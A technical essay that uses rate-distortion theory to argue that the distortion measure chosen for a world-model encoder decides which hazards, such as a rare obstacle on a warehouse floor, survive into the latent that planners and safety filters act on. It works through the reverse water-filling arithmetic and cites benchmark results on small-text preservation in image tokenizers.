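# The choice of distortion measure in compressive encoders as an unstated safety specification

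## Encoders, rate and distortion

An encoder is a function that maps an observation, such as a camera image, to a smaller internal representation called the latent. Learned control systems use encoders because a raw image contains far more numbers than a controller can usefully search over. The latent can hold less information than the observation, so the encoder has to discard some. The training loss penalizes some errors more than others, and the encoder tends to keep the information whose omission would be penalized most. Information theorists call a function that assigns such penalties a distortion measure.

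Suppose a wheeled robot is crossing a warehouse floor, and a small block in its path takes up a few dozen of the several thousand pixels in its camera image. During training, nearly all of the loss came from the walls and the robot's own motion, and almost none from small objects, so the encoder maps the floor to the same latent with or without the block. The planner chooses a route from the latent alone and picks the straight line, which is the correct choice given its input. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) documents a case of this kind in a simulated maze, where a block was plainly visible in the camera images but almost absent from the latent.

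### The rate-distortion function

The theory of this trade-off between size and error goes back to Claude Shannon. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, considered a source that emits letters from a finite alphabet, and a table whose entry $d_{ij}$ is the distortion from reproducing letter $i$ as letter $j$. The average distortion of a code is the sum of these entries, each weighted by how often that substitution happens.

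The table is the distortion measure. In the more general form that Cover and Thomas (1991) give in *Rate Distortion Theory*, it is any function $d(x,\hat{x})$ that assigns a non-negative cost to using $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$. The other quantity is the rate, the average number of bits the latent carries about the observation. Mutual information, written $I(X;\hat{X})$, measures it: the number of bits by which knowing $\hat{x}$ reduces, on average, the uncertainty about $x$. The rate-distortion function $R(D)$ is then the smallest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below a limit $D$:

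$$R(D) \;=\; \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\,\le\, D} \; I(X;\hat{X})$$

For a given distortion measure $d$ and limit $D$, $R(D)$ is the fewest bits per symbol that any encoding rule $p(\hat{x}\mid x)$, random ones included, can carry while keeping average distortion at or below $D$. No code that meets this limit can use fewer bits per symbol, and codes that compress long blocks of symbols together can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. For a Gaussian source with variance $\sigma^2$ and squared error as the distortion measure, $R(D)=\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$ when $D \le \sigma^2$, so each extra bit per symbol cuts the best achievable squared error by a factor of four.

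A binary source shows how much the choice of $d$ matters. Suppose one frame in a hundred contains an obstacle, and the code outputs either "obstacle" or "clear". If either kind of mistake has a distortion of 1 and the average distortion may be at most 0.01, the formula for binary sources gives a rate of zero. A code that always outputs "clear" is wrong one time in a hundred, which meets the limit, and it needs no bits. Recording the obstacles perfectly would take only about 0.08 bits per frame. If the distortion for a missed obstacle is raised to 100 and nothing else changes, always outputting "clear" gives an average distortion of 1, and always outputting "obstacle" gives 0.99. Both exceed the limit, so any code that meets it must now use bits to record obstacles.

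The theory does not determine which table is right. Shannon's function depends on the source and the distortion measure, and Cover and Thomas open the problem with "given a source distribution and a distortion measure". The mathematics works equally well if $d$ counts wrong letters or squares differences in brightness, and it also works for measures based on decisions. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that compares a simplified model of an environment with the original. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two in the long-run value of any action in any state.

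The standard theory does build in one choice, which is to average the distortion. Cover and Thomas remark that someone might prefer to limit the largest distortion of any single symbol, and that the theory does not directly cover this case. The difference matters for safety because the average can stay low despite a rare, large error if the common errors are small enough.

Squared error is the usual distortion measure for continuous data, largely because it is simple. But Cover and Thomas noted that a speech recording shifted slightly in time has a large squared error against the original, though a listener would hear almost no difference. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Mahmood and Wagner (2021), in *Lossy Compression with Universal Distortion*, point out that some users of an image compressor prefer a sharp picture with invented detail, while others prefer a blurred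 one. In the standard setup, designers fix the measure before they build the code, but Mahmood and Wagner study an encoder that receives it only at run time.

A code designed for one distortion measure may have users who care about another. *Source Coding with Mismatched Distortion Measures* (Niesen, Shah and Wornell, 2008) derives the best guarantee on the second measure that follows from meeting a target on the first. For some pairs of measures there is no guarantee, because a code can meet the target while its distortion under the users' measure is arbitrarily large. When both measures are weighted squared errors, the guarantee depends on the ratio of their weights. If the users' measure weights errors in some direction a hundred times as heavily as the design measure does, and the ratio is no larger in any other direction, the guarantee is a hundred times weaker. The guarantee therefore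 disappears as the design measure's weight on that direction goes to zero. These are worst cases over all codes that meet the design target. A particular code may do much better, but nobody can infer that from its score on the design measure.

### The variational autoencoder as a compressor

The variational autoencoder (VAE), a common kind of neural network, comes fairly close to a Shannon code, though it is not one. Its encoder turns each image $x$ into a probability distribution over latents $z$, and its decoder is trained to rebuild $x$ from a sample of $z$. The training loss has two terms. The first, the reconstruction term, is the average negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true image; if the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed variance, this amounts to squared pixel error. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution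 for a given image is from a reference distribution shared by all images. If the two distributions are the same for every image, the latent carries no information about the input image.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, read the reconstruction term as the distortion $D$ and the KL term as the rate $R$. Training then minimizes

$$D + \beta R$$

and $\beta$ acts as an exchange rate. One more unit of rate is worth paying for only if it lowers the distortion by at least $\beta$. A small $\beta$ gives a detailed latent, a large one gives a sparse latent, and $\beta=1$ is the ordinary VAE. Alemi and colleagues also show that the KL term is an upper bound on the mutual information between image and latent, so the true information content can be lower than the KL term suggests.

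A good total loss does not show that the latent holds any particular information. In a toy experiment, Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden two-valued variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with the observations (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An ordinary VAE learned to reproduce the data distribution almost perfectly, but its latent carried only 0.0002 nats because the decoder was flexible enough to model the data without it. When they trained the same model to a target rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the two values of the hidden variable as two clusters.

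The coefficient $\beta$ governs how much information the encoder keeps in total, while which information it keeps depends on the reconstruction loss. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, observe that earlier rate-distortion work on VAEs mostly varied $\beta$ and treated the reconstruction loss as fixed. They instead replaced part of the squared pixel error with errors measured by other neural networks. At a given $\beta$, the trained latents then carried less information, and when Strano and colleagues held the rate constant, the encoder spread its precision differently across the latent.

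The same paper describes limits of the analogy with Shannon's theory. A finite encoder network is not an ideal code, the KL term is only an upper bound on the information, and training can settle on a suboptimal solution. The formula for $R(D)$ therefore does not predict what a particular network will store. But the loss still contains the trade-off that the formula describes. If storing a feature raises $\beta R$ by more than it lowers $D$, training pushes the encoder to drop it.

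### World models, planners and safety filters

A world model is a learned model that encodes observations and predicts how the latent changes under actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) with popularizing the idea that an agent can learn a compressed model of its environment and train a controller inside it, and names PlaNet and Dreamer as the systems that developed it for control from pixels. In the textbook's notation, the encoder computes $z_t=e(o_t)$ from the pixel observation $o_t$, and a predictor generates the next latent from only $z_t$ and the action $a_t$. *DWM* (2026), a paper on separating the effects of actions from other changes in the world, describes the latent as "the representation on which all downstream prediction and planning operates". Some world models give the latent a fixed size and have no explicit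 rate term, so the rate-distortion frame fits them more loosely than it fits a VAE.

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and in these systems it works entirely on latents. Hara and Suzuki (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Supervise What Decides Success*. The encoder turns the current image and a picture of the goal into two latents. The planner samples many candidate action sequences, and the predictor computes the final latent for each. The planner ranks the candidates only by the squared distance between their final latents and the goal latent, then samples again near the best ones. After several rounds, the robot carries out all or part of the best sequence and plans again from a new image. Because the encoder produces both the current latent and the goal latent, an encoder error distorts both the starting point and the goal, as *Rethinking Planning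 Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) notes.

Omission can also be partial. In one of Hara and Suzuki's tasks, stacking cubes, a trial succeeds only if the robot's hand ends within 2 cm of its goal position. When they estimated the hand position from the latent by linear regression, the median error was 3.2 cm. Three large pretrained encoders had errors between 2.1 and 4.0 cm, also above the 2 cm tolerance. The latent included the hand position, but too coarsely for the distance score to reliably separate successful trials from narrow failures.

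Information about an obstacle can also be lost after encoding, when the predictor imagines future states. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) studied a world model in a driving simulator. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to detect obstacles from the model's encoded state. It ranked a scene with an obstacle above a clear one 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the predictor's imagined states, its score fell to 71% after 15 steps. Without obstacle coordinates supplied from the simulator, the car avoided none of the obstacles. The study covers a single trained model, and part of the decline may come from using the probe on a kind of state it was not trained on. The results suggest that a good encoder is necessary but not sufficient for such a planner.

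A safety filter checks a proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. In a latent safety filter, this check also runs on the latent. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier to mark a region of latent space as failure, then uses the world model's imagined futures to find the latents from which the robot can still avoid that region. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a version that, at run time, compares the resulting safety value with a small margin and either lets the action through or hands control to a fallback policy. Such a filter has no more direct access to the pixels than the planner has. One exception is a design that Mootz and colleagues include in their comparison, which gives the filter a second encoder of its own that takes in the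 camera image directly.

### Hazards and proxies

A hazard is a state or action that leads to a harm the designers want to avoid. The block on the warehouse floor makes driving straight ahead a hazard, whether or not any loss function penalizes it. A proxy is a measurable target that designers optimize in place of their actual goal. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking that goal once someone optimizes it.

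Hara and Suzuki's experiments give a mild example of a proxy diverging from its goal. The goal was to stack cubes, and accurate readout was a reasonable proxy for it. Adding the hand position to the training targets cut the readout error on the stacking task from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm, but supervising the hand alone did not raise the success rate. With V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder from Meta, the readout improved but the success rate fell.

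A reconstruction loss is also a proxy if the designers want a latent that a robot can act on safely. An engineer who chooses squared pixel error for its simplicity also sets how heavily the encoder is penalized for losing the block, probably without thinking of this as a safety decision. The claim at issue is that whoever picks the distortion measure decides which facts about the world later components can act on.

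## How a distortion measure decides what is discarded

For Gaussian data and squared error, an exact formula determines which information an ideal encoder keeps. Suppose a camera frame from the warehouse varies in three independent ways: the overall brightness, the robot's position along the aisle, and the grain of the concrete floor. Each component has a Gaussian distribution, and the distortion is the sum of their squared errors. The encoder divides a limited number of bits per frame among the three components.

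### Reverse water-filling

If a component gets no bits, the decoder's best output is the component's average value, so the squared error equals the component's variance. Each bit cuts the error to a quarter, so the first bit spent on a component with variance 8 lowers the error by 6 and the second by only 1.5. When a component's error is $D_i$, a small fraction of a bit lowers it at a rate of $2\ln 2 \times D_i$ per bit. The next fraction of a bit therefore lowers the total error most when spent on the component with the largest remaining error.

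Let the variances be 8 for brightness, 2 for position and 0.4 for the floor grain. The encoder uses its first bit on brightness, which lowers the brightness error from 8 to 2, the same as the position error. It then lowers both errors together, and one more bit for each brings them to 0.5. If the budget is three bits per frame, it stops there. The floor grain gets no bits because its error of 0.4 was never the largest.

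Cover and Thomas prove that this procedure gives the smallest total error, and they call it reverse water-filling. The common error of the components that get bits is the water level, $\theta$. A component with variance $\sigma_i^2$ receives

$$r_i=\max\left\{0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right\}\ \text{bits, and its error is}\quad D_i=\min\{\theta,\sigma_i^2\}.$$

With $\theta=0.5$, the formula gives two bits to brightness, one to position and none to the grain, for a total distortion of 1.4. At this water level, extra bits initially reduce distortion at a rate of $\lambda = 2\ln 2\times\theta$, or about 0.693 per bit, if they go to brightness or position. Like $\beta$ in the VAE's loss, $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between bits and distortion. Bits for the floor grain would initially reduce distortion at a rate of only 0.55 per bit, so the encoder does better to use them for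 the other two components.

The smaller the bit budget, the more components get no bits. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) points out that at low rates the best code sends no information about some of the components with the lowest variance. At the lowest rates, according to *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024), only the component with the largest variance gets any bits. In the warehouse, any budget up to one bit goes entirely to brightness.

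Real pixels are correlated, since neighbouring patches of floor brighten and darken together. For Gaussian data, the same formula applies once the encoder rewrites the frame in terms of uncorrelated directions, each a fixed pattern across the pixels. The variances in the formula become the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The formula uses only the variance of each direction, so two directions with equal variance get the same number of bits, even if one matters a great deal to a planner and the other matters to nobody.

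### Weights and units

A designer can change the allocation by multiplying the squared error of component $i$ by a weight $w_i$. The formula keeps its shape, with $w_i\sigma_i^2$ in place of the variance:

$$r_i=\max\left\{0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{w_i\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right\},\qquad D_i=\min\left\{\frac{\theta}{w_i},\ \sigma_i^2\right\}.$$

Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks*, derive an equivalent rule for a satellite image compressor that favours clear ground over cloud. Raising a component's weight from 1 to $w$ adds $\tfrac12\log_2 w$ bits if the component gets some bits both before and after the change, so quadrupling the weight adds one bit. A component with zero weight gets zero bits, however large its variance. Because the components share parameters in a trained network, Furutanpey and colleagues use the formula only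 to predict the direction of a change.

If the water level $\theta$ stays at 0.5, the floor grain receives bits once its weight exceeds 1.25. At a weight of 5 it gets one bit, which cuts its error from 0.4 to 0.1 and increases the frame to four bits. If the budget stays at three bits, $\theta$ rises to about 0.79, and the errors on brightness and position rise with it. Under a fixed budget, only the ratios between weights determine the allocation, so multiplying every weight by ten has no effect.

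Weighted squared error is equivalent to ordinary squared error on a rescaled source, because multiplying a component by $\sqrt{w}$ before encoding has the same effect as weighting its error by $w$. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) proves this equivalence for Gaussian data and credits David Sakrison with the early work on weighted squared error in 1968. Changing a component's units therefore changes its weight. If an engineer switches a position reading from metres to centimetres and leaves the other inputs alone, its variance increases 10,000-fold, which has the same effect as giving its error a weight of 10,000.

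For a camera, the corresponding quantities are contrast and the number of pixels. Omitting an object that covers twice as many pixels at the same contrast adds twice as much squared error. The distortion measure thus gives every feature of the scene an implied weight, equal to the error added when that feature is lost, whether or not anyone chose that weight.

### The price of a rare hazard

We now return the small block to the warehouse floor, where it appears in one frame in 1,000, independently of the other components. If the decoder leaves the block out or draws one that is not there, the frame's summed squared error goes up by 4, nearly three times the 1.4 that the other components add on average.

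Because the block is either present or absent, the Gaussian formula does not apply to it, but the binary rate-distortion function does. Let $p=0.001$ be the block's frequency and $e$ the fraction of all frames in which the code gets it wrong. An ideal coder that works over long blocks of frames needs $H(p)-H(e)$ bits per frame, where $H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the binary entropy. If errors about the block carry a weight $w$, and $\lambda$ converts distortion into bits, the coder chooses $e$ between 0 and $p$ to minimize

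$$H(p)-H(e)+\frac{4we}{\lambda}.$$

At $e=p$ the coder spends nothing and always outputs "clear". Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives what it costs to do better: lowering the error rate a little takes $\log_2\frac{1-e}{e}$ bits per unit of error removed. For an event that happens half the time, this cost is zero at the starting point, so even a tiny weight buys some information. For the block it starts at $\log_2 999$, about 9.96. The coder records something about the block only if

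$$4w>\lambda\log_2 999\approx 0.693\times 9.96\approx 6.9,$$

which means that $w$ must exceed about 1.7. Under plain squared error $w$ is 1, and the ideal coder drops the block completely.

The coder drops the block because the loss function gives it too little weight, not because the coder lacks room. Recording the block perfectly would take $H(0.001)$, or about 0.0114 bits per frame, compared with the three bits that brightness and position already use. At 0.693 units of distortion per bit, using those 0.0114 bits elsewhere would reduce distortion by 0.0079, while leaving the block out adds only 0.004 to the average.

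A small change in $w$ has a large effect. Above the threshold, the best error rate is $e=1/(1+2^{4w/\lambda})$. At $w=2$ the coder still misses about a third of the blocks and uses 0.007 bits per frame. At $w=3$ it uses about 0.011 bits per frame, and errors fall to about 0.6% of the block's frequency, or one frame in roughly 163,000. Almost all the remaining errors are missed blocks rather than false alarms.

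Getting the same information by raising the total budget takes many more bits. With $w$ left at 1, the ideal coder starts to record the block only when the water level falls below about 0.29. By then the frame already contains a full extra bit of detail about brightness, position and floor grain.

The threshold does not depend much on the idealizations. If the decoder may also draw a half-faded block, the required weight changes by less than 1%. A coder that treats each frame separately cannot spread the bits over a long sequence, and it has to record the block either always or never. If its rate is the entropy of its output, recording becomes worthwhile at a weight of about 2. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (Flamich, Hill and colleagues, 2026) bounds the best rate for this kind of coding to within 2.45 bits for any source and any distortion measure,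 and to within $2.45/n$ bits per frame when the code handles $n$ frames together. For an event that takes a hundredth of a bit to record, the bound is useful only when $n$ exceeds a couple of hundred, so the direct calculation is more informative here.

A block's rarity has little effect on whether this coder discards it. If a block appears one-tenth as often, omitting it adds one-tenth as much to the average distortion, but the coder also has to encode it only one-tenth as often, so the two effects nearly cancel. The remaining difference is that rarer frames take more bits to identify. Identifying one frame in a million takes about ten more bits than identifying one in a thousand.

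Once the decoder knows that a frame contains a block, the block's rarity no longer reduces how precisely the coder describes it. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) analyses sources that switch between several Gaussian classes and finds that, when encoder and decoder share the class label, all classes have the same water level. A class's probability multiplies both its rate and its distortion, so it cancels out of the trade-off between them. Suppose the block's shade has a variance of 2 across the frames that contain a block. The coder uses one bit for the shade in each of those frames, the same as it uses for the robot's position in every frame. Averaged over all frames, the shade takes a thousandth of a bit per frame.

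### Encoders that rank directions by variance

Many encoders are less flexible than this. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method, keeps the directions in pixel space with the largest variance and drops the rest. A linear VAE does something similar. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) shows that it stops using a direction when the corresponding eigenvalue is no larger than $\beta$ times the decoder's variance, which serves as the water level.

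To an encoder of this kind the block is one more direction. Its coordinate is 0 in 999 frames out of 1,000 and 2 in the remaining one, since $2^2=4$. The variance is $p(1-p)\times 4$, or about 0.004, far below the water level of 0.5. The encoder keeps the direction only if

$$w\times p(1-p)\times 4>0.5,$$

so $w$ must exceed about 125. Even then the encoder uses its bits badly. At a weight of 500, the Gaussian allocation spends one bit on this direction in every frame, some ninety times what the ideal coder spends at a weight of 3, and it removes only three-quarters of the average error. The variance of a large, rare event can equal that of a faint flicker present in every frame, and a rule based on variance treats the two alike.

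The required weight grows in proportion to rarity for this encoder and with the logarithm of rarity for the ideal coder. In the table, the water level is fixed at 0.5 and the error per missed block at 4.

| The block appears in | Weight needed, ideal coder | Weight needed, encoder that ranks by variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame in 100 | 1.15 | 12.6 |
| 1 frame in 1,000 | 1.73 | 125 |
| 1 frame in 1,000,000 | 3.45 | 125,000 |

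Adding capacity is an even worse remedy here. To keep the block at a weight of 1, the water level would have to fall below 0.004, which takes more than ten bits per frame for the other components, on top of the original three.

A deep nonlinear encoder fits neither description. It can learn to detect a rare pattern and represent it using little capacity, as the ideal coder does, but training may not find that solution, particularly if the data contain few examples of the hazard. The figures of 1.7 and 125 are reference points for such a network and do not bound the weight it would need. A weight of 10, chosen because the hazard "ought to count ten times as much", is more than the ideal coder needs and too low to have any effect on the encoder that needs 125.

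### Averages, class limits, tails and worst cases

So far the distortion has been an average over all frames, but designers can keep the same measure for each frame and combine the errors in other ways. The table shows scores for a code that never records the block, counting only the error that the block causes.

| Form | What it measures | Score when the code always omits the block |
|---|---|---|
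| Average | Mean over all frames | 0.004 |
| Tail average | Mean over the worst 1% of frames | 0.4 |
| Class average | Mean over frames that contain a block | 4 |
| Worst case | Largest value in any frame | 4 |

An efficient code tends to put its errors on rare inputs. Krishnamachari gives the example of a code that compresses three binary symbols into two bits, when each symbol is 1 with probability 0.3. The best such code reproduces the four most common sequences perfectly and puts all its errors on the four rarest. On average only 8.1% of symbols are wrong, but the sequence 111, which occurs 2.7% of the time, comes out with two of its three symbols wrong.

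In the theory of short codes, the usual alternative to limiting average distortion is to limit how often the distortion may exceed a threshold. *Single-shot lossy compression* (2026) derives bounds for a version that averages the probability of a violation over everything the source may produce. This limit alone does not ensure that a code preserves a rare hazard. If the permitted failure rate is one frame in 100 and the block appears in one frame in 1,000, a code can miss every block and use only a tenth of its permitted failures.

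#### Separate limits

A separate limit for each kind of content removes that loophole. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on the individual components of a Gaussian source. In one example, two three-component sources each need 1.832 bits when the only requirement is a total error of at most 1. Splitting the same total into limits of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18 raises this to 2.144 bits for one source and 2.294 for the other. The encoder needs more bits because it can no longer make up for a large error on one component with a small error on another. The increase differs between the sources because the number of bits now depends on which components are correlated.

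Distortion limits can also apply to a hidden state that the encoder has to infer. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) sets separate limits on the error in the hidden state and the error in the observation. For Gaussian data, the solution is again a weighted form of reverse water-filling.

For the block, the natural limit applies to a class of frames. Suppose the designer requires the code to miss at most 1% of the blocks, however rare they are. The clear frames need a limit too, because otherwise a code could satisfy the requirement with zero bits by drawing a block in every frame. If false alarms are forbidden altogether, the ideal coder needs

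$$H(0.00099)-0.001\times H(0.01)\approx 0.0112\ \text{bits per frame}.$$

This is about what the weight of 3 required, because in a convex problem like this one, each limit corresponds to some weight that would produce the same result. Here, a weight of about 2.9 on errors about the block leaves 1% of the blocks missed. If the block appeared in only one frame in a million, the same 1% limit would correspond to a weight of about 4.6. For an encoder that ranks directions by variance, the limit would correspond to a weight above 125, because at any lower weight that encoder misses every block.

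To choose a weight well, the designer needs to know the hazard's frequency, its size in pixels, the water level and the type of encoder. With a class limit, the designer instead specifies the acceptable miss rate directly, and the optimizer finds the weight. But someone still has to define the class and label its frames.

#### Tail averages

Tail averages need no labels. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022) defines as the expected value of the top $100\alpha$ percent of losses. In experiments with image classifiers, the same paper found that training for a low average loss did not necessarily give a low CVaR. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the mean, the quantile and CVaR each as a weighted average of the quantiles of the loss. It argues that when most of a model's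 outputs are normal, a measure such as the mean can fail to reflect harms that appear only in the tail.

CVaR can be read as an automatic weighting scheme. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) expresses it as the average loss under the least favourable reweighting of the cases that gives no case more than $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight. With $\alpha=1\%$, the largest possible weight is 100, which is well above the 1.7 that the ideal coder needs but below the 125 needed by the encoder that ranks directions by variance.

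*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) proves that if a rare class has frequency $\tau$ and every other case has zero loss, the CVaR at level $\tau$ equals the average loss within the class. The warehouse camera does not meet that condition, because ordinary frames have errors too. If the errors on brightness, position and floor grain are independent and Gaussian, as they are for the ideal coder, they alone add up to more than about 5.3 in the worst 1% of frames. A missed block raises the total for a typical frame from 1.4 to 5.4. More than half of the frames with a missed block would therefore fall outside the tail, and most of the frames in it would be ones with badly reconstructed lighting. CVaR selects the frames with the largest squared errors, which are the dangerous ones only if the distortion measure already weights dangerous errors heavily.

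#### Worst-case limits

The strictest form requires that no reconstruction exceed a set distortion. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) contrasts this worst-case requirement with the average-case one. *Variable-length compression allowing errors* (2014) bounds the average length of codes that meet such a guarantee. How often the block appears then has no bearing on the requirement, although it still affects the rate. If the decoder must draw the block fully or not at all, any limit below 4 on the block's error forces the code to record every block, at 0.0114 bits per frame. If the decoder may draw a half-faded block, the limit must be below 1 to have the same effect, because a block drawn at half strength has an error of only 1 whether or not a real one is there.

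Guarantees of this kind are routine outside robotics. *Rate-Distortion Bounds for Heterogeneous Random Fields on Finite Lattices* (Sinha, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes compressors for scientific simulations, such as SZ and ZFP, that keep the reconstruction error within a tolerance the user sets. A tolerance on each pixel of a camera image would make the block's size irrelevant. If the block's contrast with the floor were more than twice the tolerance, no single reconstruction could be within the tolerance for both the empty floor and the floor with the block, even if the block covered one pixel. The drawback is that the encoder would also need bits to preserve every reflection, scuff mark and speck of sensor noise with enough contrast, in every frame.

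## What reconstruction, perceptual and reward-based losses treat as important

Most designers choose a type of loss, which implicitly weights each feature of a scene, instead of setting every weight themselves. Pixel losses compare brightness values, perceptual and realism losses approximate what a viewer would notice, and target-based losses measure the effect on something the designer has picked, such as reward. Each type gives the block on the warehouse floor a different weight.

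### Pixel reconstruction

A pixel loss compares each pixel of the reconstruction with the same pixel of the original and adds up the differences. With squared error, an object's implied weight is its area times the square of its contrast with whatever the decoder would draw in its place. If the block covers 36 pixels and differs from the floor by a third of the full brightness range, leaving it out adds $36\times(1/3)^2=4$ to the frame's error. Leaving out a faint shadow that covers 1,000 pixels and darkens them by a tenth of the range adds 10, two and a half times as much. With absolute differences, another common choice, the ratio rises to more than eight.

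The autoencoder in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper on world models reproduced the brick patterns on the walls of a Doom video game in detail, although the patterns did not affect play. In a car-racing game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles, which did matter. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training the encoder together with a model that predicts rewards, but noted that the encoder might then need retraining for each new task.

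In *Small features matter*, a 2025 workshop paper, Ikram, Christ and colleagues raise the same worry, arguing that pixel reconstruction may favour irrelevant features over small but important ones. They trained DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer, with an added loss for predicting future latents, and report better world models and better performance on Atari games and on control tasks with distracting backgrounds. This evidence is indirect, because higher scores do not show which small features the encoder regained.

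Direct measurements come from image generation, where encoders called tokenizers turn a picture into a compact grid of codes or numbers. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured how much small text and facial detail survives. They collected 76,126 words in 6,000 images and kept only words that a text-recognition program could read in the original. They then ran each image through an encoder and its decoder and had the program read the words again. The table gives results for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

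| Encoder | Small words still readable | Large words still readable |
|---|---|---|
| None (image resized only) | 86.1% | 98.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50.7% | 94.9% |
| SD-XL | 6.9% | 70.9% |
| LlamaGen (16-fold downsampling) | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| VQGAN | 0.05% | 3.1% |

Video encoders show the same pattern. Nvidia built the Cosmos family of encoders for world models. In low-resolution video, the more strongly compressing of two Cosmos versions with continuous latents kept 0.45% of small words and 49% of large ones readable. Resizing alone kept 76% and 96% readable.

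Wu and colleagues found that adding 230,000 text-rich images to an encoder's training data raised the share of readable words only from 3.0% to 3.9%. Halving the downsampling factor, which gives the encoder four times as many codes per image, raised the share from 3.0% to 26%. Both results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a feature's frequency matters little and extra capacity lowers the water level for every feature.

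### Perceptual losses

VQGAN and the many tokenizers that follow its recipe train on a perceptual loss as well as pixel error. The perceptual loss passes the original and the reconstruction through a pretrained network and compares the activations inside it. The usual choice, LPIPS, uses an image classifier and weights its channels to match people's judgements of which image patches look alike. The loss therefore gives a high weight to features that strongly change those activations. Blurring a texture changes them strongly, so designers add the perceptual loss to counter the overly smooth pictures that pixel losses alone tend to produce.

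LPIPS still penalizes the loss of small objects only slightly, because it averages errors over the whole image. Wu and colleagues found cases in which every standard score was misleading. The encoder VA-VAE beat another, UniTok, on two pixel-based scores, on LPIPS, and on a measure of overall realism, but only 37% of words were readable after VA-VAE, compared with 45% after UniTok. VA-VAE did preserve faces better, but an engineer who cared about text and chose by these scores would have picked the worse encoder.

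The result depends heavily on which network compares the images. In *InsightTok*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that text and faces fill so little of a typical image that the rest of the scene dilutes their training signal. Their method detects text and faces, crops those regions from the original and the reconstruction, and compares the features that text-reading or face-recognition networks extract from the crops. It adds the differences to the usual loss.

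The resulting tokenizer, InsightTok, describes a 512 by 512 pixel image with 1,024 codes of 14 bits each. It left 53% of words readable, compared with 24% for the best earlier tokenizer of the same size, and had slightly lower pixel error. So codes at that rate could hold more of the text, but the standard loss did too little to make the encoder preserve it. The tokenizers also differ in their training data, so the new loss may not account for the whole gap.

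Yue and colleagues multiply each region's error by its share of the image's area, because tiny text is hard to reconstruct and would otherwise dominate training. The decision is reasonable for a poster generator, but it again penalizes the loss of small text less than the loss of large text. Only 16% of small words were readable, up from 2%.

### Realism and invented detail

Pixel and perceptual losses compare each reconstruction with its original, while a realism loss compares reconstructions as a group with real images. In practice, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two groups, and the decoder learns to produce reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as real.

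Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added this requirement to Shannon's theory. They measure realism by a divergence $d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$ between the distribution of real images and the distribution of reconstructions, which is zero when the two are identical. Writing $\Delta$ for the ordinary distortion measure, they define the rate-distortion-perception function as

$$R(D,P)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)} I(X;\hat X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D,\quad d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\le P.$$

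A smaller $P$ requires more realistic output. Blau and Michaeli prove that, for nearly any distortion measure, perfect realism requires extra bits at some levels of distortion. For squared error, they also prove that $R(D,0)\le R(D/2,\infty)$, so an encoder can achieve perfect realism without using more bits if its designer accepts up to twice the squared error.

The floor grain from the earlier example shows where the extra error comes from. With no bits for the grain, a decoder that minimizes squared error draws a smooth, average floor, with an error of 0.4. A realistic decoder has to draw some grain, so it generates a random pattern, which doubles the error to 0.8. A viewer can at least see that the smooth floor is missing detail, while the random grain looks like a real floor.

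The consequence is worse for the block. Suppose the latent holds no information about it. To match the statistics of real frames, the decoder must draw a block in one frame in 1,000, and it can only pick those frames at random. It then misses 99.9% of the real blocks and draws nearly as many that do not exist. With $p = 0.001$, its error rate is $2p(1-p)$, or about 0.002, twice that of a decoder that always draws a clear floor. Yet its realism score is perfect, because blocks appear as often in the reconstructions as in reality and the loss gives zero weight to whether a particular block is there.

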